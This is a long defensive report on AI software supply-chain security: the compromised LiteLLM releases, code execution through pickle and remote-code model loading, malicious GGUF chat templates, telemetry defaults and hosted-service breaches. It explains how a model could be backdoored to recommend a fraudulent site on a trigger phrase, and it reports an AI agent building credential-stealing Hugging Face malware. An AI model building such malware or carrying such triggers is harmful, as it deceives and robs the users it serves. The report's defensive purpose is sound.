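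The official pipeline then built, signed and published LiteLLM 1.107.0. The malicious package was on PyPI for 1 hour and 44 minutes, from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October. LiteLLM's staff learned of the attack shortly before 13:00. The container images were available for longer, from 11:46 to 14:20, because the team had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry.

Some early reports describe a different start to the attack. In its updates on the first day, LiteLLM said it believed the attacker had found the GitHub token in the logs of an internal gateway that was reachable from the internet. The company has left those updates online but says Wang's account replaces them.

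### What the October malware took

Singh (2026) explains in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* that the October release contained a credential stealer and a backdoor, both of which ran every time Python started. The backdoor let the attacker send more code to the machine. As with agent-framework, anyone cleaning up has to delete the malicious files before running pip.

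The stealer took much the same credentials as the March malware, along with browser passwords and the tokens of AI coding tools. It was also better suited to attacking LiteLLM because it copied the model providers' keys from the LiteLLM proxy's database, according to KIberblick's *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (2026). A company that had moved its keys from its programs' settings to the proxy, which is usually good practice, would still have lost them.

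Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud logins to see which AI models those logins could access, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. The security company Wiz identified this as LLMjacking, in which criminals run AI models on stolen accounts and the account owners are billed. A victim that waited until the next morning to replace its keys could already have been charged for the attacker's use.

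Wiz put the downloads at about 49,000, or some 470 a minute. PyPI's count for March was about 780 a minute. LiteLLM had more users by October, so the lower rate may mean more of them had pinned their versions. However, the two counts come from different organisations, and neither includes container images. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach through the October release, and nobody had identified the attacker.

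### What the March reforms could stop

After March, LiteLLM set out to remove the weaknesses that Trivy had exposed. The team replaced its credentials, deleted about 6,000 old code branches and separated testing, security scanning and publishing into isolated environments. It adopted Trusted Publishers for PyPI, began signing its container images and moved releases into their own repository. It also hired Google's Mandiant to investigate and published the hashes of earlier versions it had checked.

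| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Malicious Trivy scanner in the build pipeline, which could read the PyPI token | Master key exposed in May, which led to the GitHub owner's token |
| How the release reached users | Direct upload to PyPI | Official pipeline, to PyPI and the container registries |
| What the March reforms would have stopped | The theft of the token, since the scanner would have run apart from the publishing credentials | Only the first attempt to redirect releases; the owner's token overrode the restrictions |
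| Who was unaffected, and why | Users of the official Docker image and LiteLLM Cloud, whose dependencies were pinned; people who installed from GitHub, where the code was clean; anyone who stayed on an older version | Customers on the private enterprise release, because the attacker published only to public registries; anyone who stayed on an older version |
| What LiteLLM changed afterwards | Isolated build steps, short-lived publishing tokens, signed images | Revocation of all internal tokens, a new signing key and later no stored key, a private registry for urgent fixes |

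The reforms probably made the second attack harder. With Trusted Publishers, there was no permanent PyPI token to steal, so the attacker had to work through GitHub and took 11 days to publish anything after getting the owner's token. But the reforms protected the pipeline from the software running inside it, and the October attack came through an account that could rewrite the pipeline. The approval rule offered little protection because anyone with the owner's token could switch it off.

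Both attacks also stemmed from incomplete clean-ups. Aqua replaced its credentials in a way that left an intruder with access, and LiteLLM removed an exposed key from view without disabling it. A check of LiteLLM's code or its dependencies would not have revealed either failure.

During the October response, LiteLLM removed every member except one trusted account from its GitHub organisation and began revoking all its tokens. Since 15 November it has signed releases without a permanently stored key, according to LiteLLM's security blog. This leaves no signing key for an attacker to steal, but it would not have exposed version 1.107.0 as compromised, because the official pipeline built and signed that version. The private registry gives companies fixes for the most severe vulnerabilities before attackers can learn from publication how to exploit them.

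The official Docker image was safe in March but dangerous in October. The attacker's image appeared under the version number 1.107.0 and the tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable", so even users who had chosen "main-stable" could receive it. Operators who had pinned an older version were safe both times, and waiting one day before installing new releases would also have kept the malicious packages out. For container images, operators have to pin the digest, a hash of the image's contents, instead of a tag.

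## Can a downloaded model run code on the machine that loads it?

A downloaded model can run code if its file format allows instructions, if its repository includes scripts that the user agrees to run, or if a bug in the loading software lets code run despite the user's settings. The support assistant uses a model that an outside developer published on Hugging Face, and pinning the company's packages does not protect against code in that model.

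### How a pickle file runs code

Pickle is Python's built-in way of saving an object to a file and restoring it later, and PyTorch has long used it for model weights. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out in order as it reads the file. Most are harmless, such as creating a number or adding it to a list. But one kind imports a function by name from the software on the machine, and another calls that function with values stored in the file.

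An ordinary model file in Python's pickle format rebuilds its weights by naming a PyTorch function that assembles a tensor (a block of numbers) and supplying the function's inputs. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how an attacker can instead name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command. Python calls either function in the same way while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. The command can steal the same keys as a malicious package. Python's documentation warns users to unpickle only data they trust.

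Some other formats have the same weakness. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* gives the example of Keras, a framework whose saved models can include a layer type that runs code.

### What safetensors stores

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format so that people could share weights without sharing code. According to the format's documentation on Docs.rs, a file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header is structured text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape and position. The numbers in the tensors come after the header.

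The safetensors format has no instruction for importing or calling a function, so the loader has nothing to execute. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, but the format's simplicity makes one less likely. Hugging Face says the security company Trail of Bits has audited the format. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) reports that safetensors is now the default format on its hub.

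The company could load the assistant's model safely like this:

1. The operator requests an exact commit of the repository, so that later changes by its owner have no effect.
2. The download tool fetches the safetensors files, the configuration and the files that control how the software splits text into pieces. It leaves out pickle files and Python scripts.
3. The operator compares the files' hashes with those recorded when the company approved the model.
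4. The inference server reads the configuration to find the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers, and uses its own installed code for that architecture. If it has none, it stops, because the operator has not given it permission to run code from the repository.
5. The server reads the header's length, refuses anything over 100 megabytes, and checks that the tensors listed in the header fit the file.
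6. The server copies the numbers into memory and starts answering requests.

### How many models still use pickle?

Kellas and colleagues examined Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9 percent of them contained pickle models, and 21 percent offered no other format. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 10,023 similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. They found pickle models in 929 (9.3 percent), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

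The first study covered repositories of any age and identified formats by file extension alone. The second covered only new repositories and checked doubtful files. The difference between their results therefore doesn't necessarily mean that pickle use fell by four fifths in a year. The most likely explanation is that most new models avoid pickle, but many older models that rely on it are still in use.

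Teams that need a pickle model can restrict what it does. Since version 2.6, PyTorch by default allows a pickle file to call only functions on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 15.4 percent had a model that this restriction would block. Some libraries therefore switch the restriction off. Flair, a text-analysis library, does so to load its own models, one of which has had over a million downloads.

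PickleBall, a tool by Kellas and colleagues, builds a more precise list of approved functions by analyzing a library's source code to find which ones its models need. It loaded 79.8 percent of 252 harmless models and blocked all 84 malicious ones. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes another tool that enforces an approved list during loading.

A team can also convert a pickle model to safetensors once and use only the converted copy. Conversion normally requires loading the pickle file, so it should be done on an isolated machine that holds no credentials. Many Hugging Face repositories keep the old pickle file beside the converted one, so the team should set its loader to accept only safetensors.

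### Custom code that users agree to run

Weights are useless without code that describes how to combine them. For common architectures, that code is already in libraries such as Transformers. A researcher who invents a new architecture may publish the necessary Python files with the weights. To load the model, users then have to set `trust_remote_code`, an option that lets Python run those files.

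In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) found custom code in 36,697 of about 2.1 million Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74 percent. They also read more than 600 developer discussions and found that many users thought the option that allows this code to run only let the library read descriptive information about the model.

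On 24 November 2026 someone published a fake model, llama-3.2-1b-tuned, on Hugging Face. Its configuration directed the loader to Python files that stole credentials from anyone who had turned on `trust_remote_code`. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which summarises research by the security company JFrog, an AI agent had built the model and exposed its own API key while testing it. Five hours later the same account published another model, which had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

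An operator who needs custom code can have someone read it and then pin that exact commit.

### Configuration files and chat templates

Refusing custom code protects users only if the loading software enforces that setting, and in 2026 researchers found several cases where it did not. In Transformers before version 5.3.0, a malicious configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code without the user's permission, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026). Red Hat (2026) recorded another flaw in version 5.2.0 that let an image-matching model's configuration override the user's setting.

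Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, reported similar flaws in Diffusers, Hugging Face's image-generation library, which people install about 200,000 times a day. GCVE's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) explains the main one. The developers had put the permission check in the function that downloads a model, not where the library loads the code, so any route that skipped the download function also skipped the check. Version 0.38.0 fixed this.

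Storing the weights as safetensors would not have prevented these attacks, because the configuration is a separate file. The defence is to update the loading library promptly, even if that requires an exception to a cooldown.

CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, has described a less serious flaw. Its *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026) reported that some versions saved a repository's code before asking the user's permission, though they still asked before running it. CERT/CC warned that a later load might run the saved file. Hugging Face disputed this in a reply published by CERT/CC, arguing that a different model would not load the file because its location includes the repository's commit identifier.

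Chat templates pose a different risk. A template arranges the user's message and any standing instructions into the text that the model receives. GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Whoever controls the template can therefore add instructions to every conversation without retraining the model.

In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the main campaign, the attacker hid a Windows remote-control program in GGUF files, and later changed the template so the model would print a command for unpacking the program. Loading the model did not start the malware. A person, or an agent with permission to run commands, still had to run the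 printed command. The "victims" in the title are therefore downloads, and nobody knows how many led to an infection.

Five models in 3.3 million is about one in 650,000, but this understates how much malware is on the hub because the investigation covered GGUF files, not pickle files or custom loading scripts. Approving a model only once could also have missed this campaign, because its template became dangerous only after publication. A pinned commit would have kept the earlier template, but the hidden program would still have been on the disk.

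### Repository names that change owner

Users usually request a Hugging Face model by its author's name and the model's name. If the author deletes their account, someone else may be able to register the author's name and publish a different model under the same full name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, calls this model namespace reuse. It resembles the dependency confusion attack on PyTorch, except that the name once belonged to a genuine publisher.

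Whether the operator gets a warning depends on what happened to the original model. If its author deleted it, downloads fail until someone takes over the name, as Anvilogic points out. If the author transferred it to another account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so downloads keep working. An attacker who later registers the old account name can replace the redirect with a malicious model, and the operator may have had no reason to check the name.

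SecurityWeek reported that Unit 42 tested this attack against Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that can deploy models directly from Hugging Face. In one demonstration, the researchers registered a deleted author's name, uploaded a replacement model and gained remote access when a service deployed it. An operator can prevent the switch by requesting an exact commit, because the attacker's repository won't contain that commit and the download will fail. Keeping a private copy of the approved files also lets the operator restore the model if its author deletes it.

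### What model hubs check

Siddiq and colleagues compared the protections that five hubs had documented by October 2025:

| Hub | Checks on uploaded models | Warnings about custom code |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Automatic scans for malware, risky pickle imports and exposed passwords or keys | Banners and file badges |
| ModelScope | No automatic scan documented | A warning after download |
| OpenCSG | No automatic scan documented | None documented |
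| OpenMMLab | Maintainers review contributions | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | No automatic scan documented | A prompt asking whether to trust the repository |

None of the five fully isolates custom code when a model loads, so isolation is up to users, who can run the loader in a container without credentials or open internet access.

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the hub scans every file at each commit. A file with no badge may be waiting to be scanned, or its scan may have failed, so a missing warning doesn't mean the file passed. The hub also shows results from outside scanners, including JFrog's and Protect AI's. Its badge for verified organisations confirms who owns an account, not that anyone has audited the models.

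Ordinary antivirus software does not recognise pickle attacks, so Hugging Face also lists the functions that each pickle file imports and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* warns that this check isn't foolproof and that users are responsible for deciding whether a file is safe.

The highlighted functions are often harmless. Of the 8,859 pickle files with scan results in Qin and colleagues' sample, Hugging Face had labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 files labelled unsafe and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a general-purpose Python function that an attacker could also use.

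They also tested PickleScan, the open-source scanner that Hugging Face uses, and it wrongly flagged 177 of 697 harmless files, about a quarter. Hugging Face had either failed to scan the test files or labelled them unsafe, so the rate for ordinary models could be different. The false-alarm rate was 22.8 percent among the files Hugging Face had failed to scan. Another scanner, ModelScan, raised false alarms on 4.2 percent of the files it scanned, but it could not finish scanning about 30 percent of the collection.

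Users who see frequent false alarms learn to ignore warnings. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, is designed to reduce false alarms by using a language model to assess how a file uses each suspicious function. On their benchmark, it caught all 92 malicious models and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the harmless ones, though an independent test would be more convincing. Scanners can also miss malicious files, so a clean result doesn't justify loading a pickle file with full access to a company's systems.

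Warnings about custom code are no easier to interpret. One tool that Siddiq and colleagues used found at least one weakness in 7.7 percent of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its findings concerned a common Python statement for checking assumptions. Their search for known malware patterns mainly matched harmless file formats.

### Malicious code and malicious weights

Safetensors stops a weights file from running code, but it doesn't affect what the model learned in training. The developer who fine-tuned the support model could have trained it to answer normally until a customer's message contained a certain phrase, and then to recommend a fraudulent website. The weights would still be valid numbers, so a malware scanner would find no code in the file, and the file would pass any hash or signature check.

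A reviewer can read a pickle file's instructions without running them and see which functions they would call. There is no comparable way to inspect weights, so an operator has to test the model's answers. Testing may reveal a general bias or a careless mistake, but it will probably miss behaviour that depends on a phrase the tester never tries.

The damage a model can do depends on how the surrounding software uses its answers. A support assistant that can only write text might mislead a customer. A coding agent that runs its model's commands could install malware on the developer's machine, even if loading the weights was safe. An operator can limit the damage by running the agent without access to valuable credentials and requiring a person to approve risky commands.

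## What do AI tools send to their makers, and how can an operator find out?

Even if every package and model file in a stack is genuine, the software may send out data the operator never chose to share. Many AI tools contact their makers during ordinary use. Most send only routine technical details, such as a version number or the type of graphics card, but some send the text of prompts and answers.

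### Five kinds of outgoing data

By default, the support assistant's vLLM server sends usage statistics to vLLM's makers. These cover its cloud provider, processor, memory, graphics cards, model architecture and about ten settings. The sample report in vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection* contains no prompts or answers.

Crash reports, which help makers find faults, often include a stack trace, a list of the functions running when the program failed. The error message may also quote a file path or some of the user's data. Claude Code sends its error reports to Sentry, an error-tracking company, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) states that it first removes file paths, email addresses and secrets that match known patterns. Hugging Face's text-generation server has an option to withhold stack traces.

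Update checks can reveal what a machine runs. When a program requests a model, Hugging Face's download library checks the hub for a newer version even if the latest one is already on disk. According to Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the library sends a logged-in user's access token with every request by default, so the hub could link the model to an account. LiteLLM also seems to fetch its model price list from the internet. In January 2026 someone added a faulty entry to the project's main copy, and LiteLLM reported that installations then fell back to an old local copy.

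Exported traces are detailed records of what a system did, which developers use to debug it. They often include prompts and answers. Chroma's *Backend Observability* distinguishes telemetry, which goes to the maker, from observability data, which operators collect about their own systems. But the support assistant sends its observability data to the hosted tracing service, so that data leaves the company too.

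Covert theft can look like any of these. The malware in Microsoft's agent-framework used file names that looked like routine diagnostics, so an operator can't rely on names to recognise theft.

### Three meanings of "hidden"

People who complain about hidden telemetry may mean that the maker never documented it, that it is documented but on by default, or that someone deliberately concealed it.

Most well-known AI tools document their telemetry and turn it on by default. Ray spreads AI workloads across many machines, and MLflow records experiments and stores models. Ray's *Usage Stats Collection* and MLflow's *Usage Tracking* describe what each tool collects and how to turn collection off. But the documentation helps only operators who know they have the package, and an inventory of packages does not show which addresses those packages contact.

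Documented telemetry can still be intrusive. MCP-use, a library for connecting AI agents to tools, sends telemetry by default to two outside companies, PostHog and Scarf. MCP-use's *Telemetry* describes the data as anonymized, but the data includes the text of the user's query and the agent's response. In a support assistant, that text would contain customers' names and complaints, which remain even when the user's identity is replaced with a random number.

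Gradio, which builds web pages for trying out models, documents much less. Its analytics setting is on by default, but the description in Gradio's *Environment Variables* breaks off mid-sentence, before explaining what Gradio sends. A 2024 copy of Gradio's source code added the machine's IP address to the analytics data.

Streamlit, another tool for building web apps, discloses in *Working with configuration options* that it collects usage statistics, but does not disclose where it sends them. In *Why does Streamlit send webhook requests to fivetran.com?*, Louis asked about unexplained traffic from a simple app. A Streamlit engineer confirmed that it was telemetry and said Streamlit could see that a program had called a function with two arguments of a certain size, but not the arguments themselves.

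A developer reported in *Allow AI Assistant Telemetry To Be Disabled* that an AI assistant for the Unity game engine included whole prompts and replies in its telemetry and had no setting to turn the telemetry off. A later version has supposedly addressed this.

Some attackers hide data theft behind a privacy notice. SafeDep's *README Telemetry Disclosure Social Engineering* (2026) examines a malicious package whose documentation described an invented telemetry feature and a way to opt out of it. A reviewer who noticed outgoing traffic would think the notice explained it, while the package sent stolen data to a different address. OpenSourceMalware found a similar notice in an npm package whose readable source code was harmless but never ran. Xygeni's *ConsentMask The npm Package Hiding Developer Identity Harvesting* covers a third case, in which the notice promised anonymity but omitted the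 fields that identified the developer.

### The defaults of eight tools

The table shows the defaults in each tool's official documentation. Where the documentation gives no version, the entry reflects what was online in December 2026. Chroma, a vector database, is the only one of the eight that has stopped collecting usage data, according to Chroma's *Open Source*.

| Tool | What it sends | To whom | On by default? | How to switch it off | Version or date |
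|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Hardware, cloud provider, model architecture, settings | The vLLM project | Yes | `VLLM_NO_USAGE_STATS=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` | December 2026; sample data from 0.4.0 |
| Ray | Usage data, such as which Ray libraries run | usage-stats.ray.io, every hour | Asks if someone is at the console; otherwise yes | `RAY_USAGE_STATS_ENABLED=0` before starting | December 2026; on since 1.13 |
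| MLflow | Versions, operating system and 36 types of event, including clicks | mlflow-telemetry.io | Yes, except in some automated build systems | `MLFLOW_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=true` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=true` | On since 3.2.0; documentation covers 3.8.0 |
| Hugging Face libraries | Varies by library | Hugging Face | Yes | `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1` or `DO_NOT_TRACK=1` | December 2026 |
| Gradio | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | `GRADIO_ANALYTICS_ENABLED="False"` | December 2026 |
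| Streamlit | Usage statistics, without the contents of apps | Streamlit, through Fivetran according to its engineer | Yes | `gatherUsageStats = false` in the `[browser]` settings | December 2026; engineer's reply undated |
| Chroma | No product telemetry | Nobody | No | Not needed | Since 1.5.4 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code | Performance and usage data; error reports; whole conversations if the user sends feedback | Anthropic; errors go to Sentry | Yes with Anthropic's own API; mostly off through other cloud providers | `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=1`, `DISABLE_ERROR_REPORTING=1`, `DISABLE_FEEDBACK_COMMAND=1` | 2.1.126 |

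The settings that turn telemetry off are easy to get wrong. `HF_HUB_DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` leaves telemetry on in the Hugging Face libraries, but `DISABLE_TELEMETRY=0` turns it off in Claude Code, which treats any non-empty value of that variable as true. Ray's documentation contradicts itself. It says the command for disabling collection writes "true" to a file in which "true" means enabled. MLflow's setting affects only processes that inherit it, so if a program starts another without passing on its environment variables, the new one may send data.

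A general switch may also leave some traffic enabled. Before Claude Code opens a web page, it sends the page's hostname to Anthropic to check it against a list of unsafe sites. The setting that disables all "non-essential" traffic does not cover this check, which has its own switch. Turning telemetry off can also disable unrelated features. In Claude Code, it stops the program from fetching the settings that enable some features, which can make the remote control feature unavailable.

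### Should usage statistics be on by default?

Without telemetry, maintainers of open-source software often can't learn who uses it or what goes wrong. MLflow's maintainers argue that if they asked users' permission first, only a small, self-selected group would agree, and the results would be misleading. Hugging Face's *Usage Stats Collection* says that the training library TRL sends one message each time a program creates a trainer, which helps its maintainers decide which features to invest in and which to drop. Evidence of wide use could also help a project attract funding.

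The argument for asking permission before collecting telemetry is that the people whose data leaves the machine may not know the package is there. In *Opt-In for Telemetry data to webhooks.fivetran.com*, a developer wanted to distribute a Streamlit app for others to run on their own computers. Another participant suggested including a configuration file that turns telemetry off. The developer replied that this relied on the file working in every setup, and that the risk of sending data to a third party all but ruled out Streamlit.

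MLflow's argument about biased samples is reasonable, but leaving telemetry on also produces a biased sample, because cautious organisations block it and some vendors turn it off for their customers. The example command in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* disables vLLM's statistics, so servers started with it are missing from vLLM's data. The argument is also much weaker for collecting prompts than for collecting hardware details, because vLLM can learn which graphics cards to support without seeing anyone's questions.

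Makers can reduce the conflict by collecting less. *Privacy-Respecting Type Error Telemetry at Scale* (2024) describes telemetry for the programming language Luau that includes no source code or personal information and reports only on randomly selected runs. Ray normally collects nothing from clusters that a program starts locally, so that people who use Ray only through another library don't send data to Ray's makers. In version 0.21.13, Unstructured, a library for extracting text from documents, made its telemetry opt-in.

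### Credentials in traces

On 18 March 2026, six days before the first malicious releases, LiteLLM reported a fault that could copy passwords and keys into logs. It involved guardrails, which are checks that an operator adds to a gateway, for example to block private data in prompts. While LiteLLM handles a request, it keeps the request's headers in memory, including the caller's credentials in plain text. If a custom guardrail returned the whole request instead of only the result of its check, LiteLLM logged the whole request, credentials included.

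The credentials could then appear, without any attack, in LiteLLM's spending logs and in traces exported through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for such records. If the support assistant had a guardrail like this, anyone who could view the traces at its hosted tracing service might have been able to read working keys. LiteLLM fixed the fault in version 1.82.3 and told users to upgrade to "1.82.3+" and replace any credentials that might have been exposed. That range soon included the malicious versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

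Tracing tools have had similar faults before and since. According to Intruder, LiteLLM versions before 1.44.12 masked only the first five characters of API keys in some logs. Braintrust's *LiteLLM instrumentation may record provider credentials* reports that the company's own tracing software stored keys that programs had passed directly to LiteLLM. Braintrust fixed this by recording only fields it knows to be safe, which should also keep out secrets in unanticipated fields. Upgrading does not delete the old traces, so operators still have to replace the exposed keys.

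### The email tool that copied every message

In September 2025 the security company Koi found that an npm package called postmark-mcp was secretly copying its users' emails. The package was an MCP server, a program that connects AI assistants to an outside service through the Model Context Protocol, and it let them send email through the company Postmark. Postmark had nothing to do with the package. According to Koi, the package's publisher had taken code from Postmark's official repository and released it on npm under the same name.

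The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to an outside address. This was deliberate concealment, since neither the recipient nor the AI assistant would notice anything unusual. The emails could include password resets, invoices and customer data.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September, and OSV's public malware record, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), followed on 26 September. A one-day cooldown was long enough against the LiteLLM attacks, but here it would have expired more than a week before the record appeared. Pinning an earlier version would have protected users until they upgraded. The publisher deleted the package after Koi asked about it, but installed copies kept sending emails to the outside address.

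Nobody knows how many emails the publisher received. Koi estimated 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day by assuming that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use and that each user sent 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT put all downloads of the package at 1,643, barely more than Koi's figure for one week, so the true number of emails could be much lower.

### How to audit the support assistant

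Documentation shows what the makers intended to collect, so an operator also has to measure what the software sends. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI packages send telemetry, but *Impossible to hide secret* (2026) collected users' complaints about AI code editors. One user inspected VS Code's traffic and reported that it sent source code and project files with telemetry turned off. This is a single report, but an operator can run the same kind of test.

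The company can start by listing every component of the assistant and looking up its telemetry settings. It should set these in the configuration that starts each container, not on one developer's laptop. `DO_NOT_TRACK` covers vLLM and the Hugging Face libraries, but LiteLLM, the vector database and the tracing software need separate checks. vLLM also saves a copy of its usage data in a local file, so the company can see what vLLM would have sent.

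Next, the company runs a copy of the assistant on an isolated network whose only exit is a proxy, a machine that forwards requests and records them. The copy should use invented customer data and keys that work only for the test. With the free tool mitmproxy, the company can also read encrypted requests if the test machine trusts the proxy's certificate. *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) used mitmproxy to study AI assistants in web browsers, separating requests to the assistant's own domain from those to other companies and identifying the traffic that the assistants sent in the background.

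The test has to run long enough to catch occasional traffic, such as Ray's hourly reports. The company should also restart the assistant, ask it questions and cause an error, since crash reports appear only after a failure. If the test questions contain an unusual invented name, searching the recorded requests for it will show which addresses receive customers' text.

The company then compares the recorded addresses with a list of those it expects. The gateway has to connect to the commercial model provider, and the traces go to the tracing service. A request to Hugging Face when vLLM starts is probably the update check, which the company can stop with `HF_HUB_OFFLINE=1` once the model is on the disk. If LiteLLM requests its price list, the company can block the request with little disruption. During the January fault, LiteLLM kept working from its local copy and lost cost tracking only for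 newer models. The company needs to investigate any address that nobody can explain before the assistant goes live.

An operator can then use the same list as a firewall rule in production. This is called egress control, and it works best with a separate list for each component. After loading its model, the vLLM server can respond to prompts without contacting any outside address, so the firewall can block them all, and a malicious package inside the server would have no direct way to send data out. Egress control would also have stopped the March LiteLLM malware from sending stolen data to models.litellm.cloud. Some blocks will break features. For example, if the network blocks Anthropic's address, Claude Code can't open web pages until someone changes its settings.

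The company should repeat the test after each upgrade. An earlier version of MLflow's *Usage Tracking* listed ten types of event, the current version lists 36, and MLflow has since added an identifier for each installation. The earlier version listed config.mlflow-telemetry.io as the address for organisations to block, while the current one lists the whole mlflow-telemetry.io domain. An operator who had blocked only the original address might fail to block later traffic.

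### What an audit can miss

Without decryption, a network log may show only that a machine contacted an address. In *An Empirical Study of Observability Limits in Advanced Software Supply Chain Attacks* (2026), researchers tried to reconstruct attacks from the logs a victim would have. In one case the logs showed outside connections but not their contents or size, so the researchers could not establish that anyone had stolen data. Combining several kinds of log worked better than using one, even with 90 percent of the events randomly discarded. Logging which program opened each connection, as Microsoft's Sysmon can, is particularly useful because many packages share one machine.

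The size and timing of encrypted traffic can reveal something about its contents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites an attack on AI assistants that reconstructed 27 percent of responses and inferred the topic of 53 percent from the lengths of encrypted pieces. But these methods need a model trained for each provider and give only probable answers, so they are a poor way to find out what a package sends.

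Data can also leave through an address that the operator has to permit. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) measured traffic from 20 chatbot websites and found that 17 contacted a total of 47 other companies. Microsoft Copilot, for example, sent some analytics data through its own web address, so the data didn't show up as traffic to another company. Blocking that address would have blocked the chatbot too.

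GitHub poses the same problem. If the malware in the compromised Trivy scanner couldn't reach its main address, it uploaded the stolen data to a public repository in the victim's GitHub account. Build machines often need access to GitHub, so a list of allowed addresses would not have stopped the upload.

The postmark-mcp emails probably also left through Postmark's normal service, since the malicious line only added a recipient. If so, an audit of network addresses would have found nothing wrong, but a search of the outgoing mail logs for unexpected recipients would have exposed the copies. For tools that act on a user's behalf, the operator therefore has to check both where they connect and what they do with their permitted access.

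## Is a hosted MLOps service safer than tools a team runs itself?

The support assistant's tracing service receives every exchange, and a network audit can't show what happens to the data after it arrives. The company could instead run a tracing tool on its own machines. It has the same choice for most MLOps tools, which track experiments, store and deploy models, and log what the models do. A hosted service usually gets security fixes sooner, but it gathers many customers' data and keys in one place. A self-hosted tool keeps the company's data and keys in-house, as long as someone updates it and keeps it off the open internet.

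### What hosted services hold

An experiment tracker records the settings and results of each training run, and teams often upload datasets and trained models to it. A model host such as Hugging Face holds private models and datasets, along with the passwords and keys that customers' apps need to run. Gülen (2024) reported in *It’s official, HuggingFace was hacked* that intruders accessed some of those secrets in 2024 through the part of the site that hosts demonstration apps.

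Tracing services collect more information about a company's business. LangChain's tracing service, LangSmith, handles nearly a billion events a day, according to Miggo Security. Its traces record the conversation and the model's tool use, so they can contain database queries, customer records and private source code. Customers can mask chosen inputs and outputs, but traces often keep the raw details developers need for debugging.

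Many tracing and evaluation services also store their customers' keys for model providers, so developers can rerun a prompt on a different model. Inference providers, which run open models for other companies, process every prompt their customers send.

### Stolen keys

Braintrust, which hosts tools for tracing and evaluating AI systems, learned on 4 May 2026 that attackers had entered one of its Amazon cloud accounts. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that the account probably gave them access to customers' model-provider keys. The next day Braintrust emailed all its customers, advising them to replace those keys. It confirmed that one customer was affected, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their AI usage. The attackers did not need access to customers' own machines, so pins, hashes and lockfiles offered no protection.

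Several more hosted services lost keys in the autumn. A breach of the web console for OpenCode, a coding agent, may have exposed the provider keys of 1.4 percent of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026). On 30 October the hosting platform Northflank told customers to replace every secret they had stored there, and users reported that someone else was using their AI keys, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026).

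Airbyte, which copies data between companies' systems, had a similar breach on 16 and 17 November. Tricot (2026), in *What happened in our November cybersecurity incident*, attributes it to a wave of attacks by autonomous AI agents. The attacker reached credentials stored in Airbyte Cloud, the fully hosted version. The breach did not affect the data planes of Airbyte Flex, a version that lets customers run the part that moves the data themselves. Airbyte took its cloud service offline to contain the attack and restored most copying jobs on 19 and 20 November, so the outage also affected customers whose credentials were not taken.

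Thieves use such keys to run AI models at the owners' expense, a practice called LLMjacking, as in the October LiteLLM attack. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations had run up $1 million before they cut off access (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A customer can limit the loss by giving each hosted service its own key with a spending cap, and can then revoke one key without interrupting the other services.

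### Breaches at a supplier's supplier

A hosted service has suppliers too, and its customers rarely know who they are. OpenAI used the analytics company Mixpanel to measure how developers used its API website. In November 2025, attackers used a phishing text message to get into some of Mixpanel's systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025). SiliconANGLE dates the detection to 8 November, and OpenAI dates it to 9 November.

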